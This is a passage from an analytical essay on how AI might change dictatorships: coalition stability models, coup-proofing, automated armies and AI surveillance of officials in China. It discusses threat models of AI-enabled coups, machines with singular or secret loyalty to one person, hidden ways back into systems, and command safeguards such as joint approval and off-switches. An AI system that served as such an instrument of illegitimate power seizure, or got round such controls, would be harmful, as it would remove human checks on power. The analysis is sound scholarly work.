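According to Wescott's (2021) review, the book finds that leaders who are strong when they take office can rule as they like, while those who face strong rivals have to accept such constraints. Simply comparing constrained and unconstrained rulers would therefore mix up the effect of the constraints with the effect of starting out weak. Meng compares weak leaders with each other, and finds that those who built institutions were less likely to face coup attempts and stayed in office longer. This is a fairer test,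 but leaders who manage to strike a deal may also have had more cooperative rivals to begin with.

Sharing real power also puts the ruler at risk, because an ally who can defend his share by force can use the same force to take over. The political scientist Jack Paine calls this the "threat-enhancing effect". In his model, power-sharing therefore does not always solve the commitment problem. A defence minister with his own troops can hold the ruler to his promises, but nothing guarantees that the minister will not use those troops to seize power.

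A ruler can use a party to make promises credible without giving every ally an army. In Magaloni's account, the ruler lets the party decide who gets political posts, so ambitious insiders can expect a career even if the ruler dislikes them. This works only if the party actually controls the posts and its members expect it to last. Mexico, for example, had more than 50 presidents in the four decades after it became independent in 1821, or about one every nine months. After a ruling party was founded in 1929, the country settled into a system that chose a new president every six years without violence.

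Such constraints can also weaken over time. Leber, Carothers and Reichert argue that a new leader is less likely to take all power for himself while retired leaders and party elders can still oversee him. If they are right, this protection lasts only until those elders die. Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe how China's government gradually tightened its control over society and removed the restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

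Meng's argument suggests judging any attempt to share control of AI by whether it lets elites act on what they learn. Suppose a ruler built an automated army and set up a committee to receive reports on it. The members would know what he was doing, but unless they could act on that knowledge, they would be no better off than the Politburo under Stalin. The committee would hold real power if each member commanded some of the machines, or if the machines could not move without the members' joint approval. It would also be more dangerous to the ruler, so a strong ruler would have reason to refuse it.

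### Coalitions that can expel their own members

The elites also compete with each other, and any group strong enough to expel the ruler could then expel one of its own members. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) analyses which coalitions can survive under these conditions. This working paper led to a journal article in 2008.

Each member of the coalition has a strength, which could stand for troops, money or control of machines. Any subgroup with more than half of the total strength can expel everyone else. The remaining members then face the same choice. Members anticipate this, so none of them will help expel a colleague if they expect to be expelled next. A coalition is self-enforcing, or stable, if no smaller stable subgroup holds more than half of its strength.

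Suppose a ruler has strength 5 and two insiders have strengths 3 and 4. The total is 12, so expelling someone takes a combined strength of more than 6. The two insiders together have 7, enough to remove the ruler. But the insider with 4 would then hold more than half the remaining strength and could expel the one with 3, who expects this and refuses to take part. Neither insider will join the ruler against the other, because the ruler would expel his partner afterwards. Nobody is strong enough to act alone, so all three stay.

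Now suppose AI makes the ruler stronger. At a strength of 6 nothing changes, and at 7 he only matches the other two combined. Above 7, he holds more than half of the total strength and can expel both.

If the two insiders instead have a strength of 3 each and the ruler has 4, the insiders hold 6 out of 10 and can expel him. Each would then have exactly half of the remaining strength, so neither could expel the other. They can therefore trust each other and expel the ruler, even though he is the strongest member of the coalition. The ruler is at risk until his strength reaches 6, when the insiders lose their majority. Above 6, he can expel them.

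| Ruler's strength | Insiders with 3 and 4 | Insiders with 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All three stay | Insiders expel the ruler |
| 6 | All three stay | All three stay |
| 7 | All three stay | Ruler expels both |
| 8 | Ruler expels both | Ruler expels both |

The same gain in AI-based power can have no effect, leave the ruler exposed to removal, or end power-sharing abruptly, depending on how strong the insiders are relative to each other. A ruler therefore cannot judge his safety by his own growing lead alone. At strength 5, for example, he is safer with the stronger pair of insiders because they cannot trust each other.

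An insider's gain can also endanger the ruler. If the insider with 3 in the first example took charge of an AI system and rose to 4, the two insiders would become equals. Together they would hold 8 out of 13 and could safely expel the ruler, even though his own strength had not changed.

A member may even do better by becoming weaker, as Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin find in a later paper on juntas. Two insiders with 3 units of power each are certain to expel the ruler with 4. If he gave up one unit, all three would be equal, and any two could safely expel the third. He would then have a two in three chance of being in the winning pair, if each pair were equally likely. A ruler could in principle do this by handing over part of an automated force, though he would have to convince the others that he had kept no secret way to take it back.

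The later paper also finds that ruling coalitions are larger in dictatorships than in democracies. In a democracy, a bare majority can govern without fearing that some of its members will soon eliminate the others, so the coalition is as small as it can be. Members of a dictatorship's coalition do have that fear, so they keep people they don't strictly need. The economist Gordon Tullock had expected democracies to have the larger coalitions, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that he would be right if members cared little enough about the future. In the example with 3, 4 and 5, any two members could expel the third if they all thought only about today.

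The model also assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. The second example depends heavily on this assumption, because the insiders trust each other only if they are exactly equal. If one had a strength of 3.1 instead of 3, he could expel his partner later, so the partner would refuse to join him and the ruler would be safe. In practice, two near-equals who could not tell which of them was stronger might still risk joining forces against the ruler.

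In 1957, several top Soviet leaders suspected that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to eliminate them politically, and a majority of the top leadership tried to remove him. They misjudged their strength. Khrushchev took the dispute to the larger Central Committee, which backed him, and the plotters lost their posts. An automated force could make such mistakes more likely, since insiders might not know whose orders the machines would follow until someone gave an order.

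In the model, insiders lose no strength when they expel someone, but a real fight can weaken the winners as well as the losers. If the two insiders with 3 expelled the ruler and one of them was left with only 2.5, the other could then expel the weakened one. Each would have to consider this risk beforehand, so the ruler is somewhat safer than he appears in the table.

The result also depends on how much strength it takes to expel someone. If it took more than two-thirds of the coalition's total strength instead of more than half, the coalition of 3, 4 and 5 would no longer be stable. The members with 4 and 5 hold three-quarters of the total, so they could expel the member with 3. Neither would then have enough strength to expel the other. If AI made defending a position easier than attacking it, it could similarly make small coalitions of unequal partners safe.

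Finally, expulsion is permanent in the model. In China, Deng Xiaoping lost his posts in 1966 and again in 1976, but by the end of 1978 he was the country's most powerful leader. A purged politician may still have friends in the army, support in his home region or a following in the party. The assumption that expulsion is permanent might fit an automated state better than it fits past dictatorships, because a minister whose power rests on access to a computer system loses that power when somebody cancels his access, unless he has left himself a hidden way back in.

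## The military and police: obedience, coups and automated force

A general's power usually comes from soldiers who follow his orders, and the ruler needs the same soldiers. A force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The ruler can build a strong force and risk a coup, or keep it weak and risk losing to rebels, protesters or a foreign army. Muammar Qaddafi, who took power in Libya in a coup, deliberately kept his army weak.

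Automated weapons might give rulers a strong force that never turns against them. That depends on why soldiers turn against rulers and on who would command the weapons.

### How soldiers gain leverage over a ruler

Svolik explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012) that police and security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships, but lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop an uprising of tens of thousands of people. The ruler needs soldiers for that, and the weapons and privileges that let soldiers crush an uprising also let them act against him. The police can gain leverage too. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Dragu and Przeworski model security agencies that can use their position to win political influence at the ruler's expense or to profit from corruption.

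Some rulers avoid the problem by not relying on the army. Tunisia's first two presidents, Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept it small, poorly equipped and out of politics. Soldiers could not join the ruling party, and when some tried to take part in its congress in 1979, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed the defence minister. The army helped to put down a general strike and two waves of bread riots, and each time it went straight back to barracks. In January 2011 the police could not contain the protests, and Ben Ali fled after the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied his order to help the police.

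Cuba had the opposite problem after the dictator Gerardo Machado fell in 1933. Governments needed the army to keep order and could refuse it almost nothing. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill to give the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused, and Gómez's successor did not challenge the army.

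Between these extremes, the two sides bargain by taking risks. Soldiers threaten to intervene, and governments defy them to find out whether they mean it. Svolik calls this brinkmanship and uses an elected leader, Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif, as an example. In 1998, when Sharif was popular, he forced out an army chief who wanted a permanent role in government. In 1999, when he was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew him.

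This reasoning leads to the main result of *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013), that soldiers are most likely to intervene when the popular threat is intermediate. If the threat is small, the ruler does not need them, and if it is very large, they get what they ask for without a coup. Svolik reports that data on military interventions in many countries support this pattern. A low number of coups therefore does not prove that a ruler controls his generals, since Batista got his way in 1936 without one.

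If AI let the police handle crowds that now require soldiers, a ruler in Ben Ali's position would gain most directly, because he could keep his army weak without becoming vulnerable to protest. A ruler in the position of the Cuban presidents might go through a dangerous period first. As he needed the army less, he would have reason to start refusing its demands while it could still overthrow him. Svolik's model predicts the most interventions in that situation.

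### Why a serious threat can keep generals loyal

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) dispute the usual account of the dilemma, that a ruler is in most danger of a coup when outside threats force him to strengthen his army. They argue that this is wrong because a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. When Mali's military overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, the new leaders still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight.

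In their model, ruling the country is worth 1 to a general, and death or prison is worth 0. Serving the ruler is worth b, which is higher for members of groups the regime favours. Attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by c. His army has strength x, which combines his skill with the resources he receives. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, and the outside threat, foreign or domestic, has strength T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of their combined strength.

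A loyal general only has to defeat the outside threat, so loyalty is worth:

b × x / (x + T)

A disloyal general has to defeat the ruler's guards and then the outside threat, so a coup is worth:

x / (x + 1) × x / (x + T) − c

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b at 0.25 and c at 0.3. For an army of strength 4, those values give the following results:

| Strength of the outside threat | Chance that the army defeats it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
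|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general rebels if the threat is 1 and stays loyal if it is 4. The switch comes at about 3.3.

A ruler who knows how large the threat is can always prevent a coup by adjusting the army's strength. Under the paper's assumptions about skill and cost, he would choose an army of strength 4 against a threat of 4, and the general would stay loyal. Against a threat of 1, he would prefer an army of strength 3 but has to limit it to about 2.2 to keep the general loyal, which makes the army less effective in a fight.

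A ruler who misjudges the threat risks a coup or a defeat. If he expects a threat of 4 and builds an army to match, but the threat is only 1, the general has a strong army and a weak enemy, so the general rebels. If the ruler expects a threat of 1 but faces 4, his army of 2.2 is loyal but has only a 35% chance of winning. Generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do, so McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, causes coups.

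Some evidence supports this. McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge's finding that coups are less likely while a country is at war, and another study that finds the same for international crises. During a war, rulers and generals have little room to disagree about whether the enemy is dangerous. But war also keeps officers busy and far from the capital, which could also explain why coups are less likely, and nobody has a good direct measure of how much rulers and generals disagree. A serious threat does not guarantee loyalty either, since Mali's soldiers staged a coup in the middle of a rebellion.

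The model also assumes the general loses everything if outsiders win. In Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, soldiers can defend the ruler, overthrow him, or let outsiders take over. Egypt's generals let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and then proposed constitutional principles that would have given them sole control of the military budget. A general who expects to keep his post under the opposition has less reason to fear a strong opposition.

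AI could change several terms in this model. If it gave the ruler his own reliable estimate of the threat, he would be less likely to build the wrong army. The estimate would help much less if officers ran the sensors and chose what to pass on. Automated guards would help more directly. In the example, raising the guards' strength from 1 to 4 cuts the chance of a successful coup from 80% to 50%, and the general then stays loyal whatever the threat. The ruler could safely have a strong army again, as long as nobody else could take control of the guards.

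### Coup-proofing and its costs

Rulers already have ways of making coups harder, which political scientists call coup-proofing. The most studied method is counterbalancing, which means setting up rival armed units outside the regular army, such as a presidential guard or a militia.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin finds in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that coups are more likely to fail against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival units. This is mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist, rather than because plotters find it harder to coordinate. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new unit raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, notes that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, so even a ruler who improves his odds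 has reason to fear the next attempt. Another reviewer of the book, at the Oslo research institute PRIO, writes that their own statistical work left them unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

A rival unit also has a commander, who may turn it against the leader it protects, as Tchiani did with Niger's presidential guard in 2023.

Other measures keep officers apart. Rulers rotate commanders before they can build a personal following, station units far from each other, fill them with soldiers from other regions, and make them communicate through headquarters. These measures make coups harder to organise, but they can hinder defence just as much. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares Iraq with North and South Vietnam, argues that armies fight badly when rulers restrict training and communication and promote officers for loyalty. Saddam Hussein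 loosened his controls during the war with Iran, when his regime's survival was at stake. Hamilton College's interview with De Bruin, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, lists weaker armies and more repression of civilians among the drawbacks of rival units.

Recruiting officers from the ruler's own family, region or ethnic group, by contrast, gives them more to lose. Saddam staffed his security services largely with people from Tikrit, his home area, and the Asads in Syria favoured their own Alawi minority. Alawi officers had reason to fear that they would all fall with the regime, and many fought hard for it after 2011, although the army collapsed in December 2024. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, favouring the general's group raises b. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the general with an army of 4 would stay loyal even against a threat of 1, because loyalty would be worth 0.40 and a coup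 still 0.34.

The groups left out may fight the regime from outside. McMahon and Slantchev cite Philip Roessler, who argues from research on sub-Saharan Africa that rulers who exclude rival ethnic elites from the armed forces trade the risk of a coup for the risk of a civil war. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Chestnut Greitens compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines and argues that security forces split into rival agencies and drawn from narrow groups use more violence against civilians, partly because they know less about the population.

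Scholars disagree about whether rulers should also prefer incompetent officers. In a 2011 model by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a competent adviser can tell when the ruler's enemy is weak and he would benefit from betrayal, so the ruler hires a less able one. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the ruler should appoint the best general available and give him fewer troops. In their model, competence has no downside for the ruler, while an incompetent general wastes expensive resources. Their argument requires the ruler to limit those resources accurately, which they say he often cannot do.

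Rulers pay soldiers to stay loyal. Svolik compares the businesses the Egyptian and Syrian armies ran with the gifts Roman emperors gave their guards. Jonathan Powell (2012) found fewer coup attempts where military spending per soldier was higher. But McMahon and Slantchev point out that military budgets cover both salaries, which make the current regime more attractive to soldiers, and weapons, which make a coup more likely to succeed.

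An automated guard would in effect be another rival unit. De Bruin's results suggest that it might defend the ruler more reliably than a human unit, because soldiers in a coup have to consider which side will win and machines would not. But the results also suggest that setting it up could provoke a coup, if officers learned of the plan and acted before the guard was ready.

### From remote control to full autonomy

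The more an automated force still relies on people, the less it frees a ruler from depending on his soldiers. The table shows who can refuse orders, who can redirect the force, and who must agree before it acts.

| Type of force | Who can refuse to use it | Who can redirect it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Each operator | Operators, or whoever controls the communication links | The commander and most of the operators |
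| Supervised, with human approval of each attack | Supervisors, by doing nothing | Whoever assigns targets, with the supervisors' approval | The commander and the supervisors on duty |
| Supervised, with a human able to stop an attack | Supervisors, if they act in time | Whoever sets the mission | The commander, as long as no supervisor objects |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody on the spot, unless the machines reject some orders | Whoever holds command authority or can change the software | As few as one person |

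Remotely operated machines still need operators willing to use them. A reader's comment on the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes how remotely supervised robots would change a regime's riot control. The regime would need fewer people, and digital records would show what each of them did. They could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them. The robots could also use less lethal force because no police officer would be in danger, so the regime would be less likely to create martyrs.

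Each refusal to obey matters more when fewer people control an automated force. Suppose a regime has 1,000 robots. If 100 operators control ten each, one refusal takes 1% of the force out of action. If five supervisors oversee 200 each, one refusal takes out 20%. But a ruler can choose, reward and watch five people much more carefully than a hundred.

Whether someone supervising armed machines can resist quietly depends on what the machines do when he does nothing. If they need approval to attack, a frightened supervisor can prevent an attack by leaving his desk or claiming that the screen has frozen, much as a general in a regular army can keep his troops in barracks and wait to see who wins. If the machines attack unless somebody stops them, the supervisor has to intervene openly, and the system will record it.

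With full autonomy, no operator or supervisor is involved when force is used, so the only remaining check is whatever the designers built into the command system. Forethought suggests dividing command of the machines or requiring joint approval of orders. These are the same two arrangements that would give a ruling committee real power. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement, and raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

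The approval rule determines how many officials a ruler needs and how many can stop him. If an attack needs approval from any three of five officials, three can block it by refusing. If all five must agree, any one of them can block it. In an uprising or a coup, a ruler may have only a few hours to act, so a single refusal could lead to his removal. This gives him a strong reason to demand a system that needs only his approval. Forethought's proposals are meant for democracies, where legislatures and courts might be able to stop a leader from getting such a system.

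In April 2025, Forethought wrote that existing military AI was designed only to follow instructions and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. Remotely piloted aircraft have been widely used for years, but drones that select some of their own targets still fall far short of an army that can hold a city without soldiers.

### The argument that a ruler would no longer need supporters

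In 2016 Heather Roff argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that authoritarian regimes would want autonomous weapons for use at home, because a ruler with machines that could track and attack people would not need to pay a large police force or militia. Roff linked this to selectorate theory and suggested that such a ruler could keep the support of even his winning coalition through fear instead of rewards.

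She considered the objection that rulers need large institutions, whose members want something in return. She agreed that this had been true of every regime so far, but pointed out that all of them had relied on humans to carry out the violence. The same year, Michael Horowitz's CNAS article *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) warned that looking only at the military robots of wealthy democracies could mean missing important trends elsewhere.

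Roff's point about fear applies better to some supporters than to others. Threats can make an official turn up and sign what he is told to sign, but they are less useful with an engineer or intelligence analyst whose mistakes are hard to tell from sabotage.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument in much more detail in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They start by observing that anyone staging a coup has always had to persuade soldiers to take part, and that soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. A machine with a singular loyalty, built to openly obey one person, would remove that check. The conclusion that one person could take or hold power without human support depends on several further claims.

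One assumption is that AI-controlled robots will become able to do everything a soldier does. The report cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. That would make robots cheaper than soldiers in most countries, but nobody has yet built robots that can do the job.

Armed forces would also have to deploy such systems widely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect them to be cautious at first, then to deploy the systems under pressure from rivals, especially if AI speeds up weapons research so much that an army without the latest systems would lose. This is plausible for countries in an arms race, but many dictators mainly fear their own people and officers, so their motive to automate would be domestic.

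The claim that the machines would obey one person is most plausible for a dictatorship. In one of the report's scenarios, a government under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Lawyers, legislators and journalists in a democracy might notice the gap in the guidance, but a dictator often makes the law himself, so even a robot that obeyed it perfectly might still do whatever he wanted.

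The report argues that a ruler may need to automate only a fraction of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. Once in power, the ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems.

If a few battalions are enough to take power, a ruler could also lose it to a few battalions, or to machines of equal strength. He would be safe only if he controlled every group of machines large enough for a coup and no human unit could defeat the machines around him. If the machines were secretly loyal to somebody else, he would be in more danger than before because he would have no warning.

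### Who would have to let it happen

Machines need power, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and the people who supply them could refuse. But while soldiers who will not fire can bring down a ruler in an afternoon, a strike by drone mechanics might take weeks to have much effect, giving the ruler time to bribe, threaten or replace them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would reply that advanced robots could do the maintenance too. That would require automating much of industry as well as the army, so the ruler would rely on people for longer than if only soldiers had to be replaced.

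Somebody also has to be able to give the machines valid orders. If several people hold the command codes, the ruler has to keep those people loyal. If only he holds the codes, plotters need to capture just one person, and his sudden death could leave a large army that obeys nobody. Machines that guarded him closely would make him harder to capture, but they would not solve the problem of succession, because an heir who could take over the codes at the ruler's death might be tempted to seize power early.

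Officers are a more immediate obstacle, because in many dictatorships they help decide what the army buys. Svolik observes that soldiers who have won a privileged position try to keep it, and Gómez lost the presidency of Cuba over a budget and a schools bill. An army that saw robots as a threat to its position would have strong reasons to block them, and rulers would most want to replace the armies that are most able to stop them.

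Officers may not see automation as a plan to replace them. Generals like better weapons, and a ruler may introduce a drone unit as new equipment under an existing command. A war or an arms race would make it harder for officers to object. A ruler could also begin by automating his own guard, or wait until the army is weak. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), which studies how failed coups affect counterbalancing, treats timing as essential for rulers who want to divide their forces without provoking the army. Rulers can purge reluctant officers first, though that also carries risks.

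But if generals accept the machines because they expect to command them, the ruler may be worse off. A general with human troops has to persuade some of them to join a coup, and any of them could report him, whereas with obedient machines he might need hardly anyone. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this would lower c, the cost of attempting a coup. If c fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the general with an army of 4 would no longer stay loyal when the outside threat is 4, because a coup would be worth 0.30 to him and loyalty 0.125. The threat would have to reach 18 to keep him loyal.

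The ruler would therefore want personal control of the machines before they replaced many soldiers, and the generals would want the reverse. While both soldiers and machines are in service, the soldiers could attack the places where the machines are stored, charged and repaired. Their best chance would come early, when there were few machines to defend those sites.

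## Watching the insiders: surveillance of officials and officers

A ruler who knew which of his generals were disloyal could arrest them and stop worrying about the rest. But generals who fear him have good reason to hide what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma in 1998. The more threatening a ruler is, the less people dare to say anything that might displease him, so the less he knows about who supports him. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

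Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn this idea into a model of a ruler who is unsure how popular he is with the public. The central calculation also works for a single general. Suppose the ruler thinks there is a chance p that the general is loyal. A loyal general always praises him. A disloyal one praises him with probability q, which rises with fear. Once the ruler has heard the praise, he should put the chance that the general is loyal at:

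p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p at 60%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a disloyal general praises the ruler | Chance that a general who praises him is loyal |
|---|---|
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 60% |

In the last row everybody praises the ruler and he learns nothing.

Gehlbach and colleagues only partly accept Wintrobe's conclusion, because a repressive ruler can also mobilise his security forces more easily. In a mild regime, public praise is usually sincere, and the opposition knows this, so it does not challenge a ruler whom people praise. In a very harsh regime, praise means little, but mobilising is easy enough that the ruler can do it every time. Rulers are in danger between these extremes, when the ruler gambles that the praise is sincere and the opposition gambles that it isn't. Gehlbach and colleagues count Ceaușescu, whom the crowd jeered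 at his own rally, among the rulers who lost this gamble.

A ruler finds it harder to guard against his insiders than against the public. If he sends police to a square where nobody protests, he wastes some money. If he arrests every general in case one is plotting, he has nobody to command the army, and he needs other insiders to make the arrests. He can also discourage public opposition by winning elections he partly controls, even when some of the votes are fraudulent. He can hardly poll his generals on whether they would desert him, since a bad result would show each general how many others would desert too.

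### Why secret police become a threat

Rulers have usually relied on secret police to watch their officials and officers. The police open letters, tap telephones and recruit drivers and secretaries as informants. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a research review, lists anticipating disloyalty among elites as one use of surveillance.

The ruler then knows only what the head of the secret police chooses to report. A police chief can conceal a real plot, invent one to get rid of a rival, or let a guilty minister buy his silence. He also has armed men and a file on everyone who might oppose him.

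Some security chiefs have used this position against the ruler. In 1964 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, helped plotters remove the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, instead of warning him. In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the director of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a dinner. Other insiders fear security chiefs too. Stalin's colleagues arrested Lavrenty Beria, who had long run the secret police, less than four months after Stalin died.

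One remedy is to get rid of the security chiefs regularly. Stalin had two of Beria's predecessors shot, although this also taught the next man that good service would not protect him. Another remedy is to set up several agencies that watch each other, though each then tends to know less.

The AI systems that researchers and journalists have described so far are mostly tools for the officials who do the watching. If software could read the intercepted messages and answer the ruler's questions, he would not have to rely on a police chief to tell him what was in them, but the systems described so far are much more modest.

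### What China's inspectors can already do

Most of the public evidence comes from China, where the Communist Party's commissions for discipline inspection investigate officials for corruption and disobedience. *Reinforcing the power of China's Commission for Discipline Inspection* draws on interviews with 38 officials between 2017 and 2019 in an eastern county it calls County J. Since a reorganisation in 2018, the commissions have been able to investigate all government employees, including those outside the party. Once the party decides to investigate somebody, inspectors can obtain the suspect's bank records, track their movements and listen to their phone calls.

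This takes many people. Two inspectors have to watch each detained official at all times, so each detention occupies about 30 staff. County J had 121 inspectors, more than most counties, and could investigate at most four people at once.

Digital platforms extend surveillance to people who are not under suspicion. Zhu's *The Iron Fist in a Digital Glove* describes "Intelligent Party Building", a Chinese Communist Party programme that aims to manage, educate and discipline the party's 95 million members through apps. The platforms vary from place to place, but they record whether members take part in party activities, and a poor record can lead to a warning, public criticism or a bad entry in the member's personal file. Members take quizzes, and a well-known app awards them points for reading articles about Xi Jinping. Members also use the platforms in their ordinary work, to pay party fees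 and request leave.

These systems are in use, but Zhu notes that many of their features copy ordinary office software. They also measure participation, which is easy to fake. An official plotting against Xi would have good reason to do well in the quizzes, so a high score is weak evidence of loyalty, and the platforms are probably better at finding lazy members than dangerous ones.

*AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the investigation of Li Yong, a former general manager of the oil company CNOOC. Li had hidden more than 83% of his illicit gains abroad through associates. Investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents, business relationships and personal connections to find the people who had helped him. In August 2025, a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Yang credits data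 analysis with the breakthrough but does not say that AI performed it.

In a smaller case that did involve AI, inspectors in the city of Suihua used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to check payments to the elderly in March 2025, according to Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They found that three dead people were still receiving subsidies and that a network of corrupt officials and outsiders was behind the claims. Kam also reports that DeepSeek uncovered a bribery network involving 20 shell companies in 72 hours, work that would have taken three months by hand. She does not say where this happened or who was involved, so this report is weaker evidence than the Suihua case.

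Other systems were still plans when officials announced them. In January 2026 the party's central inspection commission called for a digital system of inspection and supervision. Yang reports that inspectors are working on big-data centres and on platforms to supervise how officials use their powers. Liu Yi, an academic whom Yang quotes, urged the authorities to build platforms that combine data from different departments on money, shareholdings and family ties. His advice suggests that much of this data is still held separately.

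The plans for police and judges are older. In 2020, Ho reported in *China plans hi-tech supervision of police officers and judges* that the party commission in charge of domestic security would develop an automated system to find procedural violations in investigations and trials. Machine learning would pick out unusual verdicts and sentences. The announcement shows that the party wanted to monitor its own police and judges, but it is not evidence that the system works.

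None of these examples involves the discovery of a coup plot, and the best-documented ones concern civilians. The anti-corruption campaign has also reached generals and two former defence ministers, but Kam does not attribute their cases to AI.

Senior officials often escape investigation even when inspectors have information about them. Between 2014 and 2016, County J's inspectors received reports about 113 relatively senior officials and opened cases against 13 of them (11.5%), compared with 97 of the 346 junior officials reported (28%). Senior officials had more means to fight back, and inspectors avoided suspects with powerful friends. Software that produced more evidence against such people would make little difference unless somebody higher up wanted to use it.

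Evidence of corruption can still be useful to a ruler. If most officials take bribes, a system that finds bribes gives him a legal reason to remove almost any of them, but it doesn't identify the ones who would betray him.

### What false alarms do to a coalition

Any system that looks for disloyal people needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must seem before it flags them. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Better software reduces the errors, but the ruler still has to choose which kind to risk.

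The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare real opponents are. In one of Anastasopoulos and Lian's examples, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it flags about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

Now suppose a ruler uses the same system on 10,000 officials, ten of whom are plotters. It flags about ten plotters and 100 innocent officials. This result is much more useful, since one in eleven of those flagged is a plotter. A security agency could plausibly investigate 110 people, but an office with County J's capacity would need about nine months to detain each of them for ten days, four at a time.

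A figure of 99% is probably generous. Software learns from past examples, and coup plots are rare. The plots that the police know about are also disproportionately those whose members were careless. With a less accurate system, the choice of threshold might look like this, using invented numbers:

| Threshold | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent officials flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: flags 50% of plotters and 0.1% of innocents | 5 | 5 | 10 |
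| Medium: flags 80% of plotters and 1% of innocents | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Low: flags 90% of plotters and 5% of innocents | 9 | 1 | 500 |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches one more plotter but flags 400 more innocent officials. Whether that is worth it depends on what the regime does to the people flagged. Secretly rechecking their bank records does little harm if they never find out. Arresting them does more, because each false alarm then means arresting someone who works for the regime and may command troops.

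Zeilberger's extension of selectorate theory, in which insiders cost more when they are unsure of their places, gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the ruler removes everyone the system flags, and an innocent insider has a chance k of getting through each period safely. If insiders expect a rival not to screen them, the simplified loyalty condition becomes:

Total payment = R / (1 / (1 − dk) − (W/S) × d / (1 − d))

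With a budget of 100, a discount factor of 0.9, and ten insiders from a pool of a thousand, the insiders' loyalty costs about 10.1 when they feel completely safe. If the ruler screens them once per period and the system wrongly flags 1% of innocents, the cost rises only to about 11. If he screens them twelve times per period and the errors fall at random, each innocent insider has about an 11% chance per period of losing his place, and the cost roughly doubles to 20.6.

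So a fairly accurate system could harm the ruler if he ran it constantly and acted on every result. In practice, however, the errors would follow patterns. Software might keep wrongly flagging the same officials because they have relatives abroad or often phone officers in other units. Most insiders would then feel fairly safe, but the few flagged repeatedly would have a strong reason to defect, even if they had been loyal before.

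The ruler could limit his screening to the people closest to him. If four of his 20 top insiders were plotting, a system that was right 99% of the time would catch all four in most screenings and accuse a loyal insider in only about one screening in six. Anastasopoulos and Lian say AI is more reliable when the state already has a suspect than when it has to search millions of people for one. Because a ruler already knows who his generals are, AI surveillance may be better suited to watching insiders than to predicting which ordinary citizens will rebel.

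But loyalty is hard to classify, however good the software is, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. In Boix and Svolik's model, allies decide whether to rebel based on what the challenger offers and how many others they expect to join. An officer with no plans to betray the ruler today might still join a coup next month if it seemed likely to succeed, so no record of his past behaviour could settle whether he is loyal.

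### Gamed numbers and flattering answers

The officials who supply the information also have their own interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Local officials underreport trouble when leaders want stability, and exaggerate threats to look hard-working when leaders want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may exaggerate the systems' reliability.

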